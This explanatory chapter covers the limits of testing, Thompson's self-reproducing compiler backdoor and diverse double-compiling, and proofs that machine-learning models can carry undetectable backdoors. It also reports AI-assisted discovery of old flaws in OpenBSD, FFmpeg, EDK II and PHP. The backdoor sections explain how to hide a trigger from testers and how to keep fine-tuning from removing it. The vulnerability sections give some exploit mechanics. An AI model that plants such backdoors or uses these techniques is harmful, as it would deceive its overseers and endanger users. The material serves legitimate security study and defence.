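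## What a search that finds nothing can prove

Lifetime studies count only flaws that somebody found. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because either the system has no flaws or the search couldn't have found them. We can use statistics to estimate how much evidence a clean result provides about accidental failures in ordinary use, but the same result may provide almost no evidence that a system is free of backdoors designed to survive testing.

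### A million clean tests

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and testers try *N* requests drawn independently from real use. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

A million tests without a failure put an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, because at any higher rate the testers would have seen a failure more than 95 percent of the time. At that bound, a system that handles a billion requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. The testers would need three billion tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day.

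The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and the testers recognise failures. Testing the Linux firewall with a billion ordinary packets would have correctly shown that it rarely failed on them, but would still have missed its flaw.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applied similar reasoning to software whose failure could kill people. Critical systems in civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with such a system would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years.

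If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and we had no opinion about its reliability beforehand, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* = *t*₀, this probability is one half. Software that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running another thousand without failure. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours beforehand, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

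This argument assumes that the program fails at a constant rate, that the tests match real operation, and that nobody changes the program, since a repair can introduce a new fault. It also assumes no strong prior belief that the program is reliable, and such a belief would be hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini showed that after a thousand hours of testing without a failure, someone can claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours only if they were almost that confident before testing. A developer's good record doesn't justify that much confidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n* has a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding again, which is only 92 percent after ten successes.

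Very reliable software exists. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but people knew this only because many switches had been running for a long time. Testing also finds fewer faults as it goes on, because the faults that show up most often are found first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A tester would almost certainly miss such a fault, but 5,000 machines running the product would together hit it about once a year.

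In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), the two researchers still thought their argument held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment would reliably detect a failure. They also objected to readers who credited them with setting a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

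### One attacker against ten million hours

Users care about how often a system fails, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson imagines a large product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code and dozens of PhDs, and can test for 10 million hours a year.

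With a million bugs to find, a tester finds about one every 1,000 hours, so Paddy, the attacker, finds one in his first year. Anderson wrote that Brian, the defender, would find 100,000 that year and have a 10 percent chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson's own assumptions give about 10,000 bugs and a 1 percent chance, which strengthens his point. Brian would need about ten years to find a tenth of the bugs, and by then Paddy would have about ten, most of them unknown to Brian.

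Anderson considered three ways out:

- Perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs 100 times as many hours, which he can get by recruiting 100 helpers, and that is still far less effort than Brian's.
- One change may remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler prevents a whole class of memory errors.
- The security-critical part of the system may be small enough for the defenders to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that vendors would accept this, because it makes applications harder to write.

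Anderson's example depends heavily on every bug being equally hard to find. Real bugs vary widely in difficulty, so two searchers tend to find the same easy ones. Herr, Schneier and Morris's rediscovery rate is 15 to 20 percent a year, far above the 1 percent in the example. Brian's chances are therefore better than the example suggests, at least against an attacker who searches in the usual way.

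*The worst truism in information security* disputes the idea that an attacker needs only one bug. Defenders can win by making an attack cost more than it is worth. If each program runs in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach, an attacker may need several flaws that work together. This makes Paddy's job harder even if Brian never finds the bug Paddy found.

### Whether open code helps the searchers

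Anderson also argued that, under ideal conditions, publishing source code helps attackers and defenders equally. He first presented this argument in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) and developed it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005).

The argument starts from a model of how software improves with testing. A bug that shows up at rate *E*ᵢ survives *t* tests with probability *e*^(−*E*ᵢ*t*). In a large system with many bugs of very different rates, the chance that the next test reveals a failure falls roughly as *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Now suppose that closing the source makes every bug λ times harder to find. The defenders' *t* tests then do the work of only *t*/λ, which leaves more bugs behind. But the attacker is also slowed by a factor of λ, so the attacker's chance of success per test is

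(1/λ) · *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*

and λ cancels out. For example, suppose defenders test an open program for 10,000 hours, and an attacker then needs 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If closed source makes bugs five times harder to find, the defenders' work is worth only 2,000 hours. An attacker with the source could find one of the remaining flaws in about 2,000 hours. Without it, the attacker needs five times as long, which is 10,000 hours again.

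This requires many independent bugs that people find at random and fix immediately. Anderson expected real systems to violate these conditions, and he thought the violations would determine whether openness helps attackers or defenders. For example, fixes are often slow. According to one study he cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. The people searching for flaws also differ in motivation. When the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally and put considerable effort into breaking the encryption, more than paid evaluators usually do.

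Bugs may also be related, so finding one can lead to others. The security processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs had a fairly obscure design, and for about 20 years hardly anyone outside the industry studied them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The 20 years without a known attack were mainly evidence that few people had looked for one.

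The ideal case lends little support to Linus's law, since open code attracts more effective searchers among both attackers and defenders. But the result doesn't apply to planted backdoors. Whoever planted one already knows where it is, so access to the code helps only the people trying to find it.

### A trigger that tests won't hit

Suppose a program behaves perfectly unless its input contains one particular 64-bit number. There are 2^64 such numbers, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take

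2^64 / 10^9 ≈ 1.84 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 585 years

and the average search would succeed after about 292 years. Each extra bit doubles these times. The xz backdoor was further out of reach, since each command had to carry a signature made with the attacker's private key.

The 3/*N* bound is still correct here. After a million clean tests, the testers can say that the program fails on fewer than 3 in a million random inputs, and the true rate is about 5 in 10^20. But the attacker knows the trigger, so they don't send random inputs and can make the program fail every time.

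A fuzzer that watches the program run can sometimes do much better. If the program checks the trigger one byte at a time and the fuzzer can tell when a byte matches, the fuzzer needs at most 256 tries for each of the eight bytes, or 2,048 in total. An attacker can prevent this by having the program scramble the input with a one-way function and compare only the result, so that a nearly correct guess looks no better than any other wrong guess. Someone reading the code would still see a comparison with an unexplained number, so the attacker also has to hide the check from readers.

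### A backdoor that is not in the source code

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how to do this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He targeted the compiler, the program that translates source code into the machine instructions, or binary, that a computer runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so people use the existing compiler to build the next one.

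As a result, a compiler can pass on information that its source code doesn't contain. Thompson's harmless example was `\v`, the code for the vertical tab character. A programmer first writes into the compiler's source that `\v` means character number 11, then builds a new compiler binary. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the new binary already translates `\v` to 11. The source no longer contains the number, but each new compiler gets it from the binary that compiled it.

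Thompson used the same trick for a backdoor:

1. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a secret password as well as the real one.
2. He added code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions whenever somebody compiled it.
3. He built this altered compiler and installed it.
4. He restored the original, clean source code.

Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong. Rebuilding everything from clean source would not remove the backdoor, because the altered compiler would insert it again.

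Decades later, Thompson sent the code to Russ Cox, who ran it in a simulator. Cox (2023) reports in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* that the code was only 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. Thompson had also tried the attack on a group at Bell Labs by letting them copy the altered compiler. A bug made that version grow slightly each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and eventually restored a clean compiler, but according to Thompson they never worked out what had been wrong. As with xz, people noticed a side effect of the backdoor that a more careful attacker could have avoided.

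Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code would protect people from untrusted code. The backdoor was in the binary, so in principle someone could have found it by reading the machine instructions. But Thompson had also altered the disassembler, the tool people would use to read them, so that it hid the backdoor.

David A. Wheeler proposed a practical check in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), based on an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Call the suspect compiler A. The check needs A's source code and a second, unrelated compiler, T:

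1. Compile A's source with A itself and confirm that the result is identical to A. Otherwise the final comparison would be meaningless.
2. Compile A's source with T. Call the result B. Its instructions will differ from A's, because a different compiler produced them, but B should behave exactly as A's source says.
3. Compile A's source again, this time with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

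If A has no hidden backdoor, A and B behave the same, so they should produce identical output from the same source, and C should match A. If A has a backdoor, C will lack it, because nobody used A to make B or C, and so A and C will differ.

T only has to be free of a backdoor that affects A's source in the same way as the one in A, and doesn't have to be trustworthy in other respects. It can be extremely slow, and the defender can choose or even write it after the attack. T must also understand the language A's source is written in, and the compiler must always produce the same output from the same input and settings.

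Wheeler first demonstrated the method on a small C compiler. For his 2009 dissertation, described on *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, he formally proved that it works under its stated assumptions. He also applied it to GCC, a large and very widely used compiler, and to a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. A match shows only that the source corresponds to the binary, so somebody still has to read the source to check it for malicious code.

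### Backdoors in machine-learning models

A defender facing Thompson's backdoor can at least compare two binaries and see a difference. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that for some models no practical test can tell a backdoored version from a clean one.

In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm, one whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing.

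The paper gives three constructions:

| Models covered | What the tester may examine | What must be hard to compute |
|---|---|---|
| any classifier | answers to inputs of the tester's choice | reversing a one-way function |
| random Fourier feature models | everything, including the weights and training data | certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions |
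| networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | everything, including the weights and training data | finding a faint pattern planted in random data |

The method for arbitrary classifiers uses digital signatures. The attacker treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's output. Anyone can run the check, but only the holder of the secret key can make a signature that passes. A tester could submit inputs for years without finding one on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs wouldn't help the tester construct new ones.

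This backdoor is hidden only from testers who can't look inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to disguise the signature check, so someone who examined the weights might recognise it. That person still couldn't trigger the backdoor without the key.

The construction for random Fourier features is more surprising, because the tester can see everything. These models have one hidden layer, whose weights the training program picks at random and never changes. It trains only the output layer. For an input *x*, the model computes

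*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) )

where the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random and the *w*ᵢ are trained. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws the *g*ᵢ from a rigged distribution. They look like ordinary random numbers, but there is a secret vector *k* for which every ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input therefore shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. All the terms change sign together, and so does the model's answer.

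To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish the rigged numbers from truly random ones, which is at least as hard as lattice problems that underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Rerunning the training would not help, because the same random numbers would produce the same model. Reviewers faced the same problem with the constants in Dual EC.

A bank could prevent this particular attack by supplying the random numbers itself. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy once someone uses it, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *k*.

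Goldwasser and colleagues proved that classifiers can contain undetectable backdoors. Their summary, that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, is too broad if it means every backdoor. They expected existing statistical methods to expose many backdoors planted through poisoned training data. Their proofs for testers with full access also cover only simple models whose hidden layer stays random. Developers of modern neural networks start from random weights and then adjust all of them, and the 2022 paper left open whether the hidden pattern could survive that. The paper therefore shows that full access to a model doesn't guarantee that a tester can find a backdoor, but it doesn't prove that a large language model can contain one that is undetectable to someone with its weights.

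### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The owner of a model might be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it, for example by training the model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can block this defense by rebuilding any neural network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training doesn't change its weights. The owner would probably find it suspicious that training had no effect, but the backdoor would still work.

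Adding noise worked better. The owner runs the model on several randomly altered copies of an input and averages the outputs. If the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise, the average is nearly the same with or without it. This works for any model, no matter how maliciously someone built it. But more noise makes the outputs less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

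Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed the idea of removal without detection further. They drew on random self-reducibility, a property of some problems that lets us work out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones. Linear functions are the classic example. If the correct answers follow a linear function *f*, then

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

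for any *r*. An owner who wants *f*(*x*) can pick *r* at random, ask the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtract. In a suitable number system, each of these questions is completely random on its own, even if *x* contains the attacker's trigger. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of random questions, the final answer is wrong at most 2 percent of the time, whatever the attacker intended for *x*.

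The defence needs no access to the model's weights, and it works even against undetectable backdoors, because it relies on a property of the correct answers that the attacker can't change. But the owner has to know that the correct answers have this property, which is plausible for some mathematical and scientific problems. For loan applications or chatbot requests, no known rule lets anyone reconstruct the right answer from the answers to random questions.

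### What a proof covers

A test covers one input, but a mathematical proof about a program can cover every input, including a secret trigger. If a login program accepts a second, secret password, engineers can't prove that it admits only people who enter the stored password, however long the secret one is. Likewise, nobody could have proved that OpenSSL's heartbeat code never copied more bytes than it had received, because it sometimes did.

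Engineers have to state a property before they can prove that a program has it. They could have proved that Log4j filled in placeholders exactly as its designers intended, and Log4Shell would still have been there, because the designers intended the lookups that made it possible. To rule out Log4Shell, someone would have had to specify that text from untrusted sources must never cause the program to download code. Anyone who thought of that requirement in 2013 would have been close to finding the flaw.

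Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that a proof can contain mistakes, whether a person or a program produced it, and that the formal model it describes may not match the real software and its surroundings. A proof about source code, for instance, doesn't cover what Thompson's compiler would add to the binary. In 1993 they knew of no application for which proofs gave practically complete assurance. Researchers have since produced machine-checked proofs for some complete programs, including seL4, a small operating system kernel. But in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

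Even a precisely stated property of a machine-learning model may be impossible to certify. One such property is that no small change to an input can reverse a classifier's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues considered a training method that always produces classifiers with this property. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method's output, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a sound one, even though a small change to any input can reverse the backdoored classifier's answer. An efficient procedure that approved the sound classifiers and rejected the backdoored ones would detect the backdoors, which their proof rules out.

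## Old flaws found by AI systems

In 2026 AI systems found serious flaws in code that people had reviewed, audited and fuzzed for years. This ability had been growing since at least 2024, when Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory error in a development version of the database SQLite. In August 2025 the entrants in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found 18 real flaws in addition to those the organisers had planted. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed twelve flaws, all of which the security firm Aisle had found with AI.

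*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) reports on a talk by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. He had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to find several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could exploit remotely. He said he had never found a flaw of this kind before.

### A short instruction and many copies

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they had used it to search for zero-days:

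1. The model ranks every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. One that handles logins or raw data from the internet gets a 5.
2. The researchers start a separate copy of the model for each file, beginning with the highest ranks. Each copy works in an isolated environment that contains the program and its source code, with a one-paragraph instruction that amounts to "please find a security vulnerability".
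3. The copy reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It finishes with either a report that it found nothing or a description of the flaw and an input that demonstrates it.
4. Another copy reads the description and judges whether the flaw is real and interesting. This step removes flaws that are technically valid but affect almost nobody.
5. Security professionals check the most severe findings before Anthropic sends them to the maintainers.

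Assigning a different file to each copy of a model reduces duplicate bug reports. Raymond's argument for Linus's law relied on readers with different habits, but a thousand copies of one model have much the same habits, so without separate assignments hundreds of them might report the same bug.

The researchers searched for unknown flaws partly because a model can't have memorised them. GPT-5's success with the xz backdoor was hard to interpret because the model may have memorised that flaw.

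### Two harmless errors in OpenBSD

The oldest flaw in the April announcement was 27 years old. It was in the TCP code of OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security. Most internet connections use the TCP protocol to make sure all data arrives.

TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiving machine acknowledges them. Since 1998, OpenBSD has let the receiver report that bytes in the middle are missing. If OpenBSD has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, OpenBSD records a "hole" from 11 to 14.

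When another acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD deletes any hole that it fills. If the acknowledgement starts beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, OpenBSD also adds a new hole to the end of the list. This code contained two errors:

- It checked that the end of the acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start. That is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.
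- If one acknowledgement deleted the only hole and also called for a new one, OpenBSD had nothing left to attach the new hole to. It wrote to an invalid address and crashed. This looked impossible, because the acknowledgement would have to start at or below 11 to delete the hole and above 20 to add another.

An attacker could satisfy both conditions because TCP's numbers have 32 bits and wrap round to zero. To compare two of them, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and checked whether the result was negative. It treated the result as a signed 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so anything larger turned negative. The method works for real traffic, where the two numbers are always fairly close together. But since nothing checked the start, an attacker could set it to 2,147,483,666:

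2,147,483,666 − 11 = 2,147,483,655, which is too large and becomes −2,147,483,641, so the start counts as below 11

2,147,483,666 − 20 = 2,147,483,646, which just fits, so the start counts as above 20

OpenBSD then deleted the hole, tried to add another, and crashed. By repeating this, an attacker could keep a machine offline.

In this example, only nine of about 4.3 billion possible starting numbers pass both comparisons, so a fuzzer choosing numbers at random would almost never pick one. A human reader could have noticed either error and reasonably dismissed it, as with the two Kerberos errors, which could be exploited only together. The flaw also went unreported in the code for most of the 22 years of OpenBSD data that Shi, Zou and colleagues studied.

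### A video frame with 65,536 slices

Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the FFmpeg library's decoder for H.264, a very common video format. Nearly every major video service uses FFmpeg, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz programs like it.

An H.264 frame consists of one or more slices, which consist of small blocks of pixels. When the decoder smooths the edges of a block, it needs to know whether the neighbouring block belongs to the same slice. It looks this up in a table of 16-bit slice numbers, which can't exceed 65,535. Before decoding starts, the program fills the whole table with 65,535 to mean "no slice here yet".

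The decoder numbers the slices with a 32-bit counter and sets no upper limit on it. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535. A block at the edge of that slice then seems to have a neighbour where there is none, and the decoder writes outside its memory. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard for an attacker to do more than crash the program.

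The code began using 65,535 as a marker in 2003, but this became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody reorganised the code. Normal videos have a few slices per frame. A fuzzer that keeps inputs which reach new code probably had nothing to guide it towards 65,536 slices, because processing the 200th slice uses much the same code as processing the second. Heartbleed was easier for the fuzzer afl to find, because the first of the two necessary changes to the input already reached new code.

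### What the searches cost

Carlini and colleagues ran their system on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. These runs found the TCP flaw and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the TCP flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. By comparison, the Core Infrastructure Initiative paid $95,000 for its audit of OpenSSL after Heartbleed.

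By April the model had produced thousands of findings that it rated as high or critical severity. Professional contractors had checked 198 reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases and came within one level in 98 percent. Anthropic sent the contractors the findings with the highest ratings first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

### A crash settles the question

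Language models often make plausible but wrong claims, so these searches would be much less useful without a quick way to test each guess. AddressSanitizer provides one for memory errors. The model writes an input and runs the program on it, and if the sanitizer reports an error, the flaw is real. Anthropic's researchers had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were genuine.

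Suppose a model makes 100 guesses about where flaws are, 95 of them are wrong, and a person needs an hour to check each one. Confirming the five real flaws takes the person 100 hours. If a sanitizer rejects the 95 wrong guesses in seconds, it takes five hours. The model can also use the sanitizer's results to revise its guess and try again, whereas a traditional static analyser only produces a list of warnings.

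Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify. Memory errors make up about 70 percent of the CVE records that Anthropic had made public by November 2026. Most of the other flaws in those records can be demonstrated almost as directly. For instance, one flaw let an attacker forge certificates that wolfSSL, an encryption library, would accept, and a tester can confirm the flaw by forging one.

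This kind of check works only if someone can specify what counts as a failure. A sanitizer would not have caught Log4Shell, and it may not catch a planted backdoor either, because the backdoor does what its author intended. The flaws that AI systems found in OpenBSD, FFmpeg, server firmware and PHP all appear to be accidental.

### Eighteen years in server firmware

EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use to build their firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts. In 2026 Google and Anthropic each used AI to find the same flaw in the part of EDK II that loads an operating system over a network, which companies often do when they set up many servers.

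The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes how an attacker who can reach a machine while it starts up over the network can send it oversized error messages that overflow a fixed block of memory. This reliably crashes the machine. An attacker who also knows the machine's firmware version can run their own code before the operating system loads. In Google's laboratory, engineers started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which is supposed to prevent this, was on.

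Both companies traced the faulty length calculation to April 2008. The Hacker News originally put the flaw's age at 16 years, counting from November 2010, when the error reached the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system.

Earlier scrutiny of this code was probably much weaker than Anthropic's account suggests. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. But in January 2024 the security firm Quarkslab published *PixieFail*, a report on nine flaws in the same networking package. SecurityWeek quotes the firm as having found them in a "cursory inspection". If nine flaws were that easy to find, earlier reviewers can't have examined the whole package closely.

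The nine flaws were also a good reason to search the package for more, but it had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. In February 2026 TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, ranked it the most urgent of its unmaintained packages. We therefore learn little from a statement that code "has been audited and fuzzed" unless we also know which parts the auditors read, what inputs the fuzzers generated, and who followed up.

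Google found the flaw, a memory error, in May with a system built on its Gemini models. The system cross-checks possible findings, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code before an engineer sees the result. Anthropic's unreleased research model found the same flaw in early September from the source code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. It also wrote a fix, tests, patches for older versions and rules for detecting attacks, which Anthropic's researchers checked.

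The fix went into EDK II on 15 October, about five months after Google's discovery. But a server gets the fix only when its manufacturer issues new firmware and somebody installs it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) dates the manufacturer HPE's first repaired firmware to 11–13 November. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported no known attacks by 2 December, but attack code was reportedly already in three public repositories.

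### A PHP flaw that people had already seen

Nearly 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of them. PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request reached the limit while PHP was preparing certain internal data, PHP could leave that data half-prepared and later treat it as valid.

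People had come close to finding this flaw several times. *php2shell* (2026), by Calif, one of the security firms that found it, starts with a similar attack on PHP's memory limit that Stefan Esser discovered in 2004. In 2020 a user reported that very long variables could exhaust PHP's memory and leave temporary files behind, which seemed harmless. In 2024 Quarkslab ran into the same problem during a paid audit. Nobody proved that an attacker could exploit it, so it remained unfixed.

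EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation blamed a delay of several months on decision-making by consensus and a shortage of specialists. As with the polkit flaw, somebody had seen the error years earlier, but nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

Calif's researchers began working on PHP at the end of July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme. They didn't expect to find anything critical, because AI laboratories had already searched PHP extensively. Within days, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they had the first part of an attack. They credit their success to asking the right questions, which they based on Esser's old discoveries. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that another security company, Wiz, independently found both flaws.

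Human guidance also mattered in an earlier Calif project, an attack on the web server nginx. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026) explains that people chose which obstacle to work on, while Claude did the detailed work of getting past it. Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw with no such help. But on code that other models have already searched, a person who knows the history of a type of attack may still help a lot.

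The maintainers of nginx released a fix two weeks after Calif's report. PHP's fix came almost twelve weeks after Calif's discovery, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* attributes to the major changes needed in the language's engine. News of the flaws leaked, so PHP's developers brought the release forward. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that a network of decoy servers received the first request resembling an attack about 16 hours before the fix came out. The decoys only recorded requests, so they couldn't show whether the attack would have worked.

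| Flaw | Introduced | Found by | Earlier scrutiny | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, TCP | 1998 | Anthropic, spring 2026 | a project that emphasises security | weeks |
| FFmpeg, H.264 | 2003, exploitable from 2010 | Anthropic, spring 2026 | heavy fuzzing and human review | weeks |
| EDK II, network start-up | April 2008 | Google in May 2026, Anthropic in September | four revisions, audits, fuzzing, nine flaws found nearby | about 5 months from the first discovery |
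| PHP, memory limit | 2012 or earlier | Calif in August 2026, Wiz separately | a 2020 bug report, a 2024 audit, searches by AI laboratories | almost 12 weeks from Calif's discovery |

### Two finders within four months

Nobody reported the EDK II flaw for 18 years, and then two companies found it within about four months of each other. If the flaw had a constant chance of discovery, with an average wait of 18 years, the chance of a second discovery within four months of the first would be less than 2 percent. The PHP flaws also had two finders. The obvious explanation is that several groups obtained similar tools at about the same time and used them on similar targets.

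If so, the older estimates that 6 to 20 percent of flaws are found by someone else within a year are probably too low for flaws that current models can find. An intelligence agency that keeps such a flaw for its own use should expect others to find it soon. Maintainers who have just received a report of a flaw from an AI system should also assume that an attacker may already know about it. For example, anyone with a comparable model could have found the EDK II flaw between May and October.

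Two cases are too few to estimate a new rate, and the press is more likely to cover a double discovery than a single one. Anthropic's records could eventually help, because the company checks its findings against earlier reports. But it counts duplicates among its valid findings and doesn't publish a separate count of them.

### Thousands of reports and hundreds of repairs

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 they were:

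| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 (94.2 percent) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Only about 12 percent of the reported flaws had a fix. Some of the rest were very recent, and 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without outside review, so they may include false alarms. There was also a backlog before reporting, as the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings but maintainers had received only 1,862 of their reports. Anthropic attributes the delay to the limited number of findings people can check and report.

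Some people doubted the April claim of thousands of serious flaws. A security briefing on stateofai.pages.dev cites the researcher Patrick Garrity, who found 75 records mentioning Anthropic in the CVE catalogue. At most 40 came from the Mythos Preview programme, and 28 of those concerned Firefox. By November Anthropic could point to 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories, with some overlap, so the early count had mostly reflected how slowly flaws become public. But Garrity was right to distinguish possible flaws from published ones. Outside firms had reviewed only 17 percent of Anthropic's candidates. They also count a flaw as valid if it is real but maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code.

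The briefing also reports that Aisle reproduced the discoveries with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. It concludes that Mythos Preview's real advance was in building exploits. Reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, because the tester already knows where the flaw is and what a correct answer looks like. Still, Aisle's twelve OpenSSL flaws show that useful searches were possible before Mythos Preview.

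Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. When Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in Firefox, it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning.

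Most of the extra work falls on maintainers. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) notes that many AI-generated reports were minor bugs or false alarms, and somebody had to read each one. Correct reports take even longer, because maintainers must write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared the installable packages when PHP moved its release forward. The PHP Foundation now wants companies that run on PHP to pay for its security work, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). OpenSSL's foundation made much the same request after Heartbleed.

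### Whether the old flaws will run out

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. People once worried that fuzzers would mainly help attackers. Attackers did benefit, but fuzzers later became a standard tool of defence. If developers search all new code before they release it, few new flaws reach users, and every repair reduces the number of old ones. The researchers expect a difficult transition, in which attackers may have the advantage for a while.

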